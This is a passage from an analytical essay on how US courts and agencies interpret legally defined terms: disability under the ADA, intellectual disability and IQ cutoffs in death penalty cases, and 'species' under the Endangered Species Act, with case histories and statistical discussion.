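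Seven of the nine justices held that courts should assess disability with any treatment or corrective device in use. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave three reasons. Congress had written "limits" in the present tense, so an impairment that would limit someone only if untreated was not enough. Congress had also called for a judgment about each individual, whereas the EEOC's approach would make every diabetic disabled because of the diagnosis alone. Her third reason, which she called critical, was that Congress had put the number of disabled Americans at 43 million. More than 100 million Americans needed corrective lenses and about 50 million had high blood pressure, so she concluded that Congress could not have meant to count people in their untreated state.

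O'Connor admitted that the exact source of the 43 million figure was unknown. She traced it, plausibly, to a survey that had found 37.3 million people with difficulty in basic activities while using their usual aids, so the survey's concept of disability resembled the Court's. But Congress had put the number in a preamble to show how large the problem was, and the Court used it as evidence of how far the definition could reach. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens relied on the legislative history, including committee reports that had told courts to disregard treatment when assessing disability. The majority did not consider the reports because it thought the text was clear enough without them.

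The sisters also argued that United regarded them as disabled. The Court disagreed, saying that United regarded them only as unfit to be global airline pilots, and that they could still fly for a regional carrier or teach. Their disability claim failed even though United had rejected them because of their eyesight.

On the same day, the Court applied the new rule to a mechanic who took medication for high blood pressure. In a third case, about a truck driver who saw with only one eye, it held that courts should also count adjustments the brain makes on its own.

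The Supreme Court narrowed the term further in *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, Kentucky, Inc. v. Williams* (2002). Ella Williams had developed carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve compression in the wrist, from using power tools on a Toyota assembly line. She could inspect paintwork, but after Toyota added a task that kept her arms at shoulder height for hours, the pain spread to her neck and shoulders. O'Connor, now writing for all nine justices, used a dictionary to define "substantially" as "to a large degree" and "major" as important. An impairment therefore had to prevent or severely restrict activities "of central importance to most people's daily lives", and its effects had to be permanent or long-term. O'Connor again cited the 43 million as proof that Congress had wanted a demanding standard. The Court counted it against Williams that she could still brush her teeth, do laundry and tend her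 flower garden, and gave much less weight to whether she could do her job.

Lower courts combined the two rulings. In *The Litigation Landscape Nearly One Decade After the Passage of the ADA Amendments Act* (2018), the legal advocacy group Equip for Equality lists conditions that judges had commonly ruled were not disabilities, including epilepsy, diabetes, multiple sclerosis, intellectual disability and cancer. Porter (2019), in *Explaining "Not Disabled" Cases Ten Years After the ADAAA*, mentions a court that ruled against a cancer patient who had died of the disease before the decision. An employee who controlled diabetes with insulin and regular meals did not count as disabled, so the employer could refuse the meal breaks needed to control it.

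Hoffman (2008) found that defendants had won well over 90 percent of ADA employment cases since the law's beginning. That figure includes losses on every ground, so the definition of disability accounts for only part of it. Porter and many other scholars blame judges' hostility to the law. Judges who read statutes by their text could reply that Congress itself had written "substantially" and "major" into the definition and had put the number of Americans with disabilities at 43 million.

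### Congress instructs the judges

Reformers first proposed an ADA Restoration Act that would have dropped the substantial-limitation requirement, so that any impairment would count as a disability. After negotiations, Congress instead passed the *ADA Amendments Act of 2008*, which President George W. Bush signed that September. Congress left the three-part definition almost unchanged but told courts how to interpret it.

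| Issue | Supreme Court, 1999–2002 | 2008 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| General approach | Strict reading, to create a demanding standard | Broad coverage, as far as the text permits |
| Treatment and aids | Count their benefits | Ignore their benefits, except for ordinary glasses and contact lenses |
| Major life activities | Those central to most people's daily lives | An open list of 18 activities, plus the operation of major bodily functions |
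| Conditions that come and go | Effects must be permanent or long-term | Assess the condition as it is when active |
| "Regarded as" disabled | The employer must believe the impairment is substantially limiting | The employer need only act because of an impairment, unless it is both minor and expected to last six months or less |

Congress still didn't define "substantially limits". According to EEOC guidance that the website Corada reproduces as *1630.2(j)(1)*, Congress feared that a new phrase would lead to more litigation over who was disabled, when it wanted cases to focus on whether employers had discriminated. Instead, Congress rejected both rulings by name, removed the 43 million finding, and gave the EEOC and two other agencies the express power over the definition that they had lacked in 1990.

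The list of bodily functions probably did more to restore coverage than any general instruction. It includes the immune system, normal cell growth and the endocrine system, which produces hormones such as insulin. A cancer patient no longer has to show difficulty in walking or washing, because cancer is itself a disorder of cell growth. A person with HIV can likewise cite impaired immune function, and a person with diabetes can cite impaired endocrine function. People with these illnesses can now rely on a medical fact that is usually easy to prove, instead of arguing about how the illness affects their daily lives. In 2011 the EEOC went further and listed conditions that would meet the test in virtually every case.

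Because of the exception for glasses, the twins would still not have an actual disability. But United had rejected them because of an impairment, which is now enough under the "regarded as" part of the definition. That part now covers almost anyone who loses a job over a lasting impairment. In exchange, people who qualify only under it cannot demand adjustments at work. Congress also required employers to justify any test of uncorrected vision. The amendments left disability benefits under their own, stricter definitions.

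### What happened in the courts

The amendments applied only to conduct on or after January 1, 2009, so for several years judges decided cases under both the old and the new law. Befort (2013) compared the two sets of cases in *An Empirical Analysis of Case Outcomes Under the ADA Amendments Act*. He coded every reported federal ruling on summary judgment (judgment without a trial) in ADA employment cases from January 2010 to April 2013. Under the new law, employers won a significantly smaller share of rulings on the ground that the plaintiff was not disabled, but judges more often found that the plaintiff was not qualified for the job. Plaintiffs gained more on the first issue than they lost on the second.

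Comparing cases from the same years is better than comparing 2005 with 2012, because the courts and the economy changed in between, but it doesn't make the two groups alike. After 2009, employers had less reason to contest an obvious disability, so the disputes that reached a ruling were probably harder for plaintiffs to win. That would make the amendments look weaker than they were. The increase in "not qualified" rulings may mean that judges were resisting the law, as Befort suspected, or that they were deciding a question they used to skip.

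In a later count limited to the new law, Porter read 976 decisions on the definition from 2014 to 2018 and judged that courts had wrongly found no disability in 210 of them, or about one in five. Another reader might classify some cases differently, but some of the mistakes were hard to dispute. Some judges and lawyers seemed not to know that Congress had changed the law. Others required a long-lasting impairment or counted the benefits of treatment.

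Widiss (2015) found the same habit of relying on precedents that Congress had overridden. Congress had rejected the old rulings but kept the phrase they interpreted, so a lawyer searching for "substantially limits" would still find years of cases applying the stricter test. Equip for Equality describes a federal appeals court that acknowledged the relaxed standard but, relying partly on older cases, ruled against a man who got two or three hours of restful sleep a night. Porter's *Disclaiming Disability* describes a different mistake, in which courts dismiss some plaintiffs' claims because they testified that they don't think of themselves as disabled. This lets the ordinary meaning of the word displace a definition that Congress wrote, whereas in the tomato case ordinary meaning filled a gap that Congress had left.

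A legislature can therefore correct a misreading without finding a better definition, but the correction may take years. Congress took more than nine years to override *Sutton*, compared with less than two for a 2007 ruling on equal pay. By 2008 the amendments' sponsors could point to soldiers returning from war with artificial limbs, whom the old rulings might leave unprotected. The amendments did not help workers who had lost their jobs before 2009.

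### An exclusion and a renamed diagnosis

The 1990 act also lists conditions that are not disabilities, including compulsive gambling, kleptomania and "gender identity disorders not resulting from physical impairments". Congress kept that list in 2008. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association dropped gender identity disorder from its diagnostic manual and introduced gender dysphoria, defined by significant distress over a mismatch between a person's gender identity and assigned sex.

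Kesha Williams, a transgender woman with gender dysphoria, sued over her time in a Virginia jail, alleging that staff had housed her with men, made her wear men's clothing and interfered with her medical treatment. A district judge dismissed her ADA claim because of the exclusion. In August 2022, in *Williams v. Kincaid*, the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit revived it by two votes to one. Epstein Becker Green's *Fourth Circuit Holds the Americans with Disabilities Act Covers Gender Dysphoria* notes that the Fourth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to take this position, and that district courts had split on the question.

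Judge Diana Gribbon Motz, writing for the majority, read the exclusion as people understood it in 1990, as Littler points out in *Fourth Circuit First to Rule ADA Protects Gender Dysphoria*. She did not argue that the statute's meaning had changed along with the manual. In her account, the old diagnosis treated a transgender identity as the disorder, while the new one concerns distress that only some transgender people have. She reasoned that Congress had excluded the identity and could not have excluded a diagnosis that did not yet exist. The 2008 instruction to favor broad coverage also supported a narrow reading of the exclusion.

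Judge A. Marvin Quattlebaum also fixed the statute's meaning at 1990 but reached the opposite result. In his dissent, which Virginia Lawyers Weekly summarized in *ADA protects gender dysphoria as a covered 'disability'* (2022), he concluded that the condition Williams described was a gender identity disorder as Congress had understood the phrase. The history gives him some support, because the manual in use in 1990 included persistent discomfort with one's assigned sex among the criteria for transsexualism, which it classed as a gender identity disorder. Many people with the new diagnosis would have qualified for the old one, and it would be odd if a professional association could shrink an exclusion in a federal statute by reorganizing its manual. Still, fixing the meaning at 1990 doesn't settle the case, because psychiatrists changed what the category was about as well as its name, and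 Congress never said whether it was excluding a label, a set of symptoms or a group of people.

The majority's second ground was that, even if gender dysphoria is a gender identity disorder, the exclusion covers only disorders without a physical cause. National Law Review's *Fourth Circuit Holds Gender Dysphoria Protected Under ADA* reports that the court relied on Williams's medical treatment and on research into possible physical causes. This was enough at a stage when judges must accept plausible allegations, but it would be weak proof at trial, because a condition that responds to hormones need not have a hormonal cause. Unlike the argument over the two diagnoses, this one depends on a fact that research could establish.

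In *Kincaid v. Williams*, the sheriff asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the exclusion covers gender dysphoria. The Court declined in June 2023, with Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas dissenting, so the Fourth Circuit's ruling binds only the courts in that circuit. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services endorsed the Fourth Circuit majority's view in the preamble to a rule under the Rehabilitation Act, which contains the same exclusion. In April 2025, under a new president, the department announced that the passage had no legal force.

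## Intellectual disability and the death penalty: a test score as a legal line

The judges in the Virginia jail case disagreed about gender dysphoria, but both sides gave a psychiatric term the meaning it had when Congress wrote it into the statute. In death penalty cases, by contrast, the Supreme Court has told courts to follow current diagnostic standards. Because a diagnosis of intellectual disability depends partly on an IQ test, the Court has also had to decide how far courts may rely on the score.

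Clinicians diagnose intellectual disability, formerly called mental retardation, when a person meets three conditions. The person's intellectual functioning, meaning the ability to reason, learn and solve problems, is significantly below average. The person also has significant deficits in adaptive behavior, the everyday skills of communicating, looking after oneself and dealing with other people. Finally, these problems began during the developmental period, which the law usually treats as ending at 18.

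An IQ test compares a person with the rest of the population. Its designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. The usual line for the first condition is 70, two standard deviations below average, and about 2 percent of people score below it. This line is a convention, and until 1973 the main American professional association drew it at 85, which about 16 percent of people score below.

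### A protected class without a definition

In 1989 the Supreme Court allowed states to execute people with intellectual disability as long as juries could consider the disability when choosing a sentence. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), it held that all such executions are cruel and unusual punishment under the Eighth Amendment. Justice John Paul Stevens relied on the fact that 18 states with the death penalty had already barred the practice. He also reasoned that people with the disability are less able to control impulses and foresee consequences, so they are less blameworthy and harder to deter.

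Stevens cited the clinical definitions but made none of them binding. According to Psychiatric Times, he wrote that any serious disagreement lay "in determining which offenders are in fact retarded", and he left the states to work out how to enforce the ban. Experts had disagreed on that question at Daryl Atkins's own trial, where one psychologist had measured his IQ at 59 and another thought he was of at least average intelligence. In 2005 a Virginia jury decided that Atkins was not intellectually disabled.

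### Margins of error and homemade tests

Florida's statute set the line at 70, and the state's courts did not let a prisoner without a score of 70 or below present any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall's valid scores ranged from 71 to 80, so the courts rejected his claim.

If someone could take an IQ test many times without learning from it, the scores would vary with mood, luck and the examiner but cluster around an average, which psychologists treat as the person's true score. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a single score and that true score. About 95 percent of scores fall within two standard errors of the true score, so clinicians report a range as well as a single score.

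In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Hall. Justice Anthony Kennedy found two faults in Florida's rule, which the Harvard Law Review summarized in *Eighth Amendment*. The state's courts refused to consider evidence that clinicians would use, such as medical and behavioral histories, and they ignored the test's standard error. Kennedy held that when a score falls within the margin of error, the prisoner must be able to present other evidence, including evidence about adaptive behavior, but he did not forbid a line at 70. Hall therefore won a hearing, and Florida could still try to show that he was not disabled.

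In 2004, Texas's highest criminal court wrote its own seven questions for deciding whether a prisoner was intellectually disabled, including whether people who knew him as a child thought he was disabled and whether he could lie effectively. It introduced them by asking whether most Texans would exempt Lennie, the farmhand in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, from execution. When Bobby James Moore claimed to be disabled, the court used these questions and gave weight to the fact that he had mowed lawns and played pool for money.

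The Supreme Court rejected this approach in 2017 and held that courts must use current medical standards, as the National Association for Public Defense's *Moore v. Texas* explains. The Texas questions came from lay stereotypes. Clinicians look for what a person cannot do, because most people with mild intellectual disability can do many things. The Texas court then reconsidered the case under a newer manual and reached the same result for much the same reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court reversed it again and found that Moore had an intellectual disability, as the local prosecutor had already conceded.

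### Who decides what the Constitution means

The dissenters in both cases objected to the source of the standard. In 2014, Justice Samuel Alito objected that the majority relied largely on the positions of private bodies, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Using bright-line cutoff IQ score to determine intellectual disability violates Eighth Amendment* (2014). Under the Court's own test, the Eighth Amendment depends on the evolving standards of American society. Alito thought the majority had replaced these with the standards of professional associations, which are unelected and can change their positions. In his 2017 dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "judges, not clinicians, should determine the content of the Eighth Amendment".

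The 1973 change shows why this objection is serious. If the constitutional ban had existed then and had followed the profession's definition, a committee of clinicians could have greatly reduced the number of people it protected. Kennedy answered in *Hall* that the legal finding is distinct from a diagnosis but that clinical practice informs it. The 2017 opinion added that states need not adopt everything in the latest manual, though they may not disregard it.

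That answer works well for measurement error. A state that relies on an IQ test can hardly ignore what the test's designers say about its accuracy. The answer works less well for adaptive behavior, because clinicians wrote their criteria mainly to decide who needs help. The American Psychological Association told the Court in a later case that the criteria were not designed for the death penalty. Whether a man can cook or keep a bank account is relevant to the support he needs, but as Alito has pointed out, it reveals little about how much he is to blame for a murder. Experts can determine which skills he lacks, but deciding whether those deficits should spare his life requires a value judgment.

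A case now before the Court concerns prisoners whose appeals ended before the diagnostic criteria for intellectual disability changed. In 2007 a Texas jury convicted Dexter Johnson of murdering Maria Aparece, whom he had kidnapped and raped. A defense expert put his IQ between 74 and 88 and saw no obvious adaptive deficits, so his lawyers did not claim intellectual disability in his first federal challenge. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, which gave more weight to how people function and stated that someone with an IQ above 70 may function no better than someone with a lower score. In 2019 a doctor concluded that Johnson met the new criteria.

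Federal law allows a second challenge of this kind only if it relies on a new and "previously unavailable" rule of constitutional law. The Fifth Circuit let Johnson proceed because the claim would have had no chance before the manual changed, and in *Johnson v. Guerrero* (2026) its judges voted nine to seven not to reconsider that decision. Judge James Ho, dissenting, pointed out that *Atkins* was older than the crime. Johnson had new scientific evidence, and Ho thought that treating it as new law would give judicial power to scientists. Sauer, Duva and colleagues (2026) took the same side for the federal government in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, noting that the American Psychiatric Association "is not a court". The Supreme Court heard argument in *Guerrero v. Johnson* (2026) on November 4 and had not ruled by late November.

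Ho has the better reading of the statute, because a revised manual is not a rule of constitutional law. But his argument concerns when a prisoner may return to court, so a judge could accept it and still use the latest manual for a prisoner's first claim. If a law adopts an outside standard along with its future revisions, the legislature should also decide whether a revision reopens old cases. Congress wrote the limits on second challenges in 1996, six years before *Atkins*, and had no reason to consider the question. If Johnson loses, Texas may execute him even if he meets the current definition.

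### Five scores and no ruling

In *Hall*, the Court did not explain what to do when a prisoner has several scores, saying only that combining them is complicated. It took up that question in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Joseph Smith had beaten a man to death during a robbery in Alabama in 1997. He had scored 75 and 74 at school, 72 before his sentencing in 1998, and 78 and 74 on tests given years later by the two sides' experts. Alabama's definition of intellectual disability requires significantly subaverage intellectual functioning, which its courts explain as "an IQ of 70 or below", and Smith had to prove this on the balance of probabilities.

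A federal trial judge called it a close case and looked at the rest of the evidence. Smith's school had classified him as disabled in seventh grade, and he had struggled to live independently, but he could read at an eleventh-grade level. In 2021 the judge found him disabled. An appeals court agreed in 2023, partly because the lowest score, with its margin of error, could mean an IQ of 69. The Supreme Court sent the case back for clarification in 2024, and the appeals court replied that it had considered all the evidence together.

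The justices heard the case in December 2025 and then dismissed it on May 21, 2026 as "improvidently granted", without deciding it. The Court therefore issued no holding on how to combine scores, but Smith keeps his victory in the lower courts and Alabama cannot execute him. The Court did not announce a vote, but The New Republic inferred a five-to-four split from the four dissents.

A simplified calculation shows why the method matters. Assume that each of Smith's tests had a standard error of 2.5 points. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.9 points, on each side of a score, so the lowest score alone gives a range of about 67 to 77, which includes 70. The average of the five scores is 74.6. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the average is 2.5 divided by the square root of five, or about 1.1. The range then shrinks to between 72.4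 and 76.8, which excludes 70.

| Method | Estimate | 95 percent range | Includes 70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score alone | 72 | 67.1 to 76.9 | Yes |
| Highest score alone | 78 | 73.1 to 82.9 | No |
| Average, independent errors | 74.6 | 72.4 to 76.8 | No |
| Average, fully shared errors | 74.6 | 69.7 to 79.5 | Yes |
| Composite, tests correlated at 0.9 | 73.5 | 71.2 to 75.8 | No |
| Composite, tests correlated at 0.8 | 72.3 | 69.9 to 74.7 | Yes, barely |

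Clinicians doubt that the errors are independent. Kennedy had warned in *Hall* that a flawed test, or one that examiners repeatedly give in a flawed way, can keep producing the same wrong score. If all the error is shared, five tests are no more informative than one. The errors are probably partly shared. With a standard error of 2.5, the range around the average excludes 70 unless the correlation between the errors is above about 0.85. With a standard error of 3, which the 1998 examiner reported, a correlation of just over 0.5 is enough for the range to include 70.

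Averaging also cannot remove a bias that pushes every score the same way. People usually do better on a test they have taken before. Average performance rose by roughly three points a decade during the twentieth century, so a test whose comparison group is eight years out of date gives scores about 2.4 points too high. If all five of Smith's scores were inflated by that much, correcting them would lower the bottom of the narrow range in the table to 70.

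Alito argued in his dissent that the errors mostly run the other way, because anxiety, poor sleep and lack of effort lower a score, so the higher results are likely to be more accurate. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who supported the dismissal, cited a professional association's view that when all the scores lie just above the line, the true score may be lower than any of them. She attributed this to regression to the mean, but that effect normally suggests that a person's true score is a little closer to average than an extreme test result.

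A better argument for the association's view is that averaging 74.6 over five tests is rarer than scoring that low on one, because most people would do better on at least some of them. A composite score accounts for this by ranking the person's combined result against the whole population's, and it comes out below the average of the scores. Alito himself praised the composite as a rigorous method. In the simplified calculation, though, it favors Alabama if the tests correlate at 0.9 and helps Smith slightly if they correlate at 0.8. None of the experts at Smith's hearing had calculated a composite score.

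A range that includes 70 doesn't make an IQ of 70 or below likely. If we take the score of 72 alone and assume that all true scores were equally likely beforehand, the chance that Smith's IQ is 70 or lower is only about one in five. Alito therefore objected that the lower courts had found only that Smith's IQ could be 70 or below, when Smith had to prove that it was. He also cited the 2017 *Moore* decision, in which the Court had told Texas not to use a prisoner's personal circumstances to pick a point within the range. He argued that if Texas could not use depression to read Moore's score upward, the lower courts could not use trouble with buying groceries to read Smith's score downward.

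Sotomayor answered that the trial judge had accepted the full ranges and then used other evidence to assess Smith's intellectual functioning, as clinicians do. Alito has the stronger case if the legal standard is Smith's IQ, and the words in Alabama's brackets suggest that it is. If the standard is intellectual functioning, the scores are only part of the evidence. *Hall* supports both readings, since it allowed a line at 70 but also called the disability "a condition, not a number".

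Justice Clarence Thomas thought the confusion was a reason to overrule *Atkins*. Sotomayor saw no crisis, because Smith's lawyers had found only 43 cases in twelve years in which courts evaluated several scores. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) confirms that the question remains open.

### What a numerical line needs

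A legislature that uses a test score as a legal line, including a score on an AI benchmark, has to decide how to treat measurement error. If it requires a margin of error, it must also specify the confidence level, which *Hall* did not do. Smith's score of 74 on the 2017 test had a 90 percent range of 71 to 78 and a 95 percent range of 70 to 79, so only the 95 percent range reached the line of 70. The law must also state what happens when the range reaches the line. It could allow more evidence, as *Hall* did, or decide the case against whoever has the burden of proof.

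The legislature should decide how to combine scores from repeated tests before anyone takes them. Alabama suggested several methods to the Supreme Court, including the median, the average and the highest score alone, after it knew all five results. Any of these might be reasonable as a general rule, but a party that can choose among them afterwards will choose the one that helps it. The same rule should cover practice effects and outdated comparison groups.

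Someone also has to decide which tests are valid. The Texas court threw out five of Moore's seven scores, and the trial judge in Smith's case admitted that the result largely depended on which expert she believed. A neutral examiner could reduce that problem, but only if the prisoner can get a hearing. Runnels (2026), in *SCOTUS denies intellectual disability claim for Texas death row inmate*, reported that Victor Saldaño's experts and the state's agreed that a Texas appeals court should hear his evidence of disability. The Supreme Court turned down his case a month after it dismissed Smith's.

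## Species: a term left open and applied by agencies

When Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, it did not explain what a species is or set a numerical cutoff like an IQ of 70. It left the Fish and Wildlife Service to apply the word on land and in fresh water, and the National Marine Fisheries Service to apply it to sea life and salmon. Biologists still disagree about what makes a group of organisms a species, and the agencies have sometimes had to decide while a dam or a housing project depended on the answer.

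### Three ways to count owls

Biologists largely agree on how species form. The National Academies' *Species Definitions and the Endangered Species Act*, a chapter of a 1995 report, gives the example of a mountain range that a rising sea turns into a chain of islands. The animals on each island come to differ from their relatives on the others until the populations can no longer interbreed. This usually takes hundreds or thousands of years or more, so a biologist who visits the islands will find some populations partway through the process and must decide whether they differ enough to be called separate species.

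Three common species concepts set different conditions for what counts as a species. The spotted owl of western North America has three named subspecies (northern, California and Mexican), and whether they count as one species or more depends on the concept used.

| Concept | What makes a group a species | Spotted owls |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological | Its members consistently differ from other groups in body form or coloring | Usually one, since the owls differ only in shade and spotting |
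| Biological | Its members breed with one another but not with other groups | One, since northern and California owls interbreed where they meet |
| Phylogenetic | It is the smallest group with its own unique combination of inherited traits | Up to three, since each subspecies is genetically distinct |

Owl researchers could agree on all the genetic and physical evidence and still disagree about how many species there are. The biological species concept also cannot be directly applied to populations that never meet in the wild, or to the many plants that reproduce asexually. Classification also depends on custom, and the National Academies committee noted that a fish biologist may give the rank of species to variation that a bird specialist would treat as a subspecies. For vertebrates, though, biologists who use different concepts usually agree on which groups are species, and most of the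 hard cases are below the species level.

### A definition wider than the word

In the Act, Congress extended "species" to those lower ranks by including any subspecies of animal or plant and "any distinct population segment of any species of vertebrate fish or wildlife" that interbreeds when mature. The U.S. Code still had this wording at the end of August 2026. The definition lets the government protect grizzly bears in the lower 48 states even though Alaska has plenty. It broadens the term by listing what it includes, but doesn't explain what a species is.

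A distinct population segment is a legal rather than biological category. The 1973 text covered any group of animals of the same species "in common spatial arrangement" that interbreed. In 1978 Congress replaced that wording with "distinct population segment" and limited the category to vertebrates. The National Academies' committee found no scientific reason for this limit. In 1979 Congress's auditors worried that the agencies could list the squirrels in a single city park. A Senate committee kept the category but told the agencies to use it "sparingly".

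The agencies must base each listing solely on "the best scientific and commercial data available", where commercial data means trade records such as catches or sales. They may not consider what a listing will cost or delay a decision to wait for a better study. Johnson (2018), in *Ecotypes and Killer Whales*, objected that an agency cannot learn from data how to apply a phrase with no scientific meaning. He proposed reading the phrase as "ecotype", biologists' term for a population adapted to its local environment.

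For species and subspecies, the regulations of the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service rely on "standard taxonomic distinctions" and on the expertise of scientists who study the group in question. The regulations therefore defer to a profession, as the law does on brain death. Population segments had no professional standard, so the agencies wrote their own in the *Policy Regarding the Recognition of Distinct Vertebrate Population Segments* (1996).

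Under the policy, a population must first be discrete. It is discrete if physical, physiological, ecological or behavioral factors markedly separate it from others of its kind, or if an international border divides them and the two countries treat the animals or their habitat differently. The agencies conceded that the border rule was sometimes a matter of policy rather than science, but thought it reasonable for a national law.

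The population must then be significant to the species or subspecies it belongs to. The policy lists four kinds of evidence and leaves the list open:

- The population lives in an unusual setting for its kind.
- Its loss would leave a significant gap in the range.
- It is the only natural population left.
- It differs markedly from the others in its genes.

The agencies ask whether a population is endangered or threatened only after it passes both tests. Importance to the local ecosystem doesn't count, because nearly every native population has some. When commenters asked what "markedly" and "significant" meant, the agencies said they meant the words in their ordinary senses, much as Justice Gray had read "vegetables". By 1996 they had used the category for only about 30 of the more than 300 native vertebrates on the list.

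### The fish that stopped a dam

In August 1973 David Etnier, a fish biologist at the University of Tennessee, caught a small brown fish he did not recognize while snorkeling in the Little Tennessee River. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, was building the Tellico Dam downstream. Congress passed the Act that December, and opponents of the dam petitioned the government to list the fish, by then known as the snail darter. The government listed it in October 1975, describing it as "genetically distinct", although the evidence consisted mainly of body measurements, markings and counts of fin rays.

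In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Act barred TVA from filling the reservoir, which would have destroyed the only stretch of river where the fish was known to live. The dam was almost complete, and the trial judge had estimated that stopping it would waste $53 million. But Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". The justices did not re-examine the classification. They noted that a Smithsonian panel had checked Etnier's paper, and that even specialists find darters hard to tell apart. Congress exempted the dam in 1979. Biologists later found snail darters in other rivers, and the Fish and Wildlife Service took the fish off the list in 2022.

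In January 2025 Ghezelayagh and colleagues concluded in *Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon* that the snail darter is a population of the stargazing darter, a species described in 1886. Unikowsky explains their method in *Trust the ichthyologists*, a lawyer's close reading of the study. They compared DNA from 249 snail darters and 81 stargazing darters, then made the same comparison for 12 pairs of closely related darters that biologists already accept as separate species. The two species in every pair differed more from each other than snail and stargazing darters do. The researchers also counted the anal fin rays again. Etnier had usually found 12 in snail darters and 11 in stargazing darters, but in the larger sample 11 was the most common count for both.

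The 12 pairs give the study a standard for comparison that Etnier lacked, but that standard consists of earlier decisions by darter specialists about where to divide one species from another. The DNA analysis also put snail darters on their own branch, about as far from the two groups of stargazing darters as those groups are from each other. Smithsonian magazine's *A Tiny Endangered Fish Delayed a Dam's Construction in the 1970s* reported that the lawyer who had won the case for the fish objected, calling the researchers "lumpers", biologists who prefer a few broad species to many narrow ones.

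The lawsuit might have ended the same way even if everyone had known this in 1978. The Center for Biological Diversity (2025), an advocacy group, pointed out that the original definition was still in force then and that the Tennessee River fish met it as a group "in common spatial arrangement". Once the government had listed them, TVA would have had the same duty not to wipe them out. The Center has an interest in defending the Act, but the 1973 text supports its argument.

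Under the present definition the answer is less certain. The Tennessee River fish live in a different river system from the others, so they would probably be discrete. The Center counts them as one of five separate populations of stargazing darter, and an agency would have to decide whether losing one of the five would leave a significant gap. Ghezelayagh and colleagues took no position on whether the fish would qualify as a subspecies or a population segment. *What is a species?*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues that genetic analysis cannot settle how much difference is worth paying to protect.

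Politics might have changed the outcome before the case reached a judge, because officials might have been less willing to stop a nearly finished dam for the local population of a fish that also lived in Arkansas.

Unikowsky thinks Etnier's conclusion was reasonable for its time but warns that a scientist who knows a new species will stop a project has a reason to find one. A wide definition weakens that incentive, because an opponent of the dam gains less by classifying a population as a new species if the population can get the same protection anyway.

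### Salmon from a tank

The wide definition does not let an agency protect only some of the animals within a group. Since 1991 the National Marine Fisheries Service has treated a stock of Pacific salmon as a population segment if it is an "evolutionarily significant unit". The stock must breed largely in isolation from other stocks and form an important part of the species' evolutionary legacy. The agency later acknowledged that its 1998 listing of Oregon coast coho salmon covered only the fish that spawned naturally, although it had placed nine hatchery stocks in the same unit.

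In *Alsea Valley Alliance v. Evans* (2001), Judge Michael Hogan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon accepted the evolutionary unit as a reading of "distinct population segment" but set the listing aside, because Congress had made the population segment the smallest group an agency could list and the agency had listed only part of one. According to NMFS's *Hatchery Salmon ESA Listing Review Action Plan*, the same reasoning could affect 23 of the 25 other listed salmon and steelhead populations on the West Coast.

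Hogan's reading of the text is hard to fault, but the agency had a biological reason for separating the fish. Hatcheries can release enough young salmon to hide the collapse of the wild runs, and their fish may compete or breed with wild ones. Under a policy adopted in 2005, the agency counted hatchery fish as members of the unit and then assessed whether they helped or harmed its chances of survival. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2009, deferring to the agency's judgment, as Legal Planet's *Time for NMFS to lead on hatcheries* (2009) explains. Courthouse News quoted the court as saying there was "no scientific consensus" on how hatchery and natural fish are related.

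The new policy moved the argument from the definition to the assessment of risk. Whether hatchery fish belong to a wild run depends partly on how one defines the run, but biologists can measure whether they raise or lower the number of wild young that survive. The agency listed the Oregon coast coho again in 2008.

### A songbird and a wolf

The coastal California gnatcatcher is a small gray bird that lives in scrub on some of the most expensive building land in the United States. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed it in 1993 as a threatened subspecies. The same species is common farther south in Mexico's Baja California, so the listing depends on a boundary between subspecies that only specialists can see. In 1994 a federal judge set the listing aside because the agency had not released the measurements that a researcher used to draw the boundary. The agency released them and reaffirmed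 the listing a year later.

Better data have not ended the dispute. From 2000 onward the ornithologist Robert Zink and colleagues published genetic studies that found no boundary. Critics replied that the tests were too weak to rule one out, and that the stretches of DNA studied would not reveal recent adaptation to local conditions. Patten (2015), in *Subspecies and the philosophy of science*, used the gnatcatcher to argue that biologists needed to treat genetic evidence about subspecies consistently. In 2016 the agency refused to remove the bird from the list. In 2022 two teams analyzed far more DNA and reached opposite conclusions. Both found that the birds vary from north to south, but they disagreed about whether a gradual change can mark off a subspecies.

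If the subspecies classification failed, the agency could try to list the birds north of the Mexican border as a population segment. They could count as discrete because the two countries manage the land differently. The agency would still have to show that the California birds matter to the species as a whole, a requirement that does not apply to a subspecies.

By the 1970s the last wild red wolves were breeding with coyotes, so the Fish and Wildlife Service captured the animals it judged to be genuine red wolves and bred a new population from 14 of them. It began releasing their descendants in North Carolina in 1987. Some geneticists argued that the red wolf was a fairly recent cross between gray wolves and coyotes and had never been a separate species.

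Congress asked for an independent review. In 2019, a National Academies committee concluded that the red wolf is a valid species and that the Mexican gray wolf, whose status critics had also questioned, is a valid subspecies. The committee weighed fossils, body form, behavior and DNA. It found that living red wolves are distinct from both gray wolves and coyotes and get some of their ancestry from the historical red wolf. It also warned that DNA from old specimens could change its conclusion.

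If such DNA did show that the red wolf was a recent cross, the definition would not clearly cover it. The definition includes groups below the rank of species, but a population segment has to be a segment of some species, and a cross between two species is not clearly a segment of either. The agencies proposed a policy on hybrids in 1996 but never completed it.

### The petition for a fixed definition

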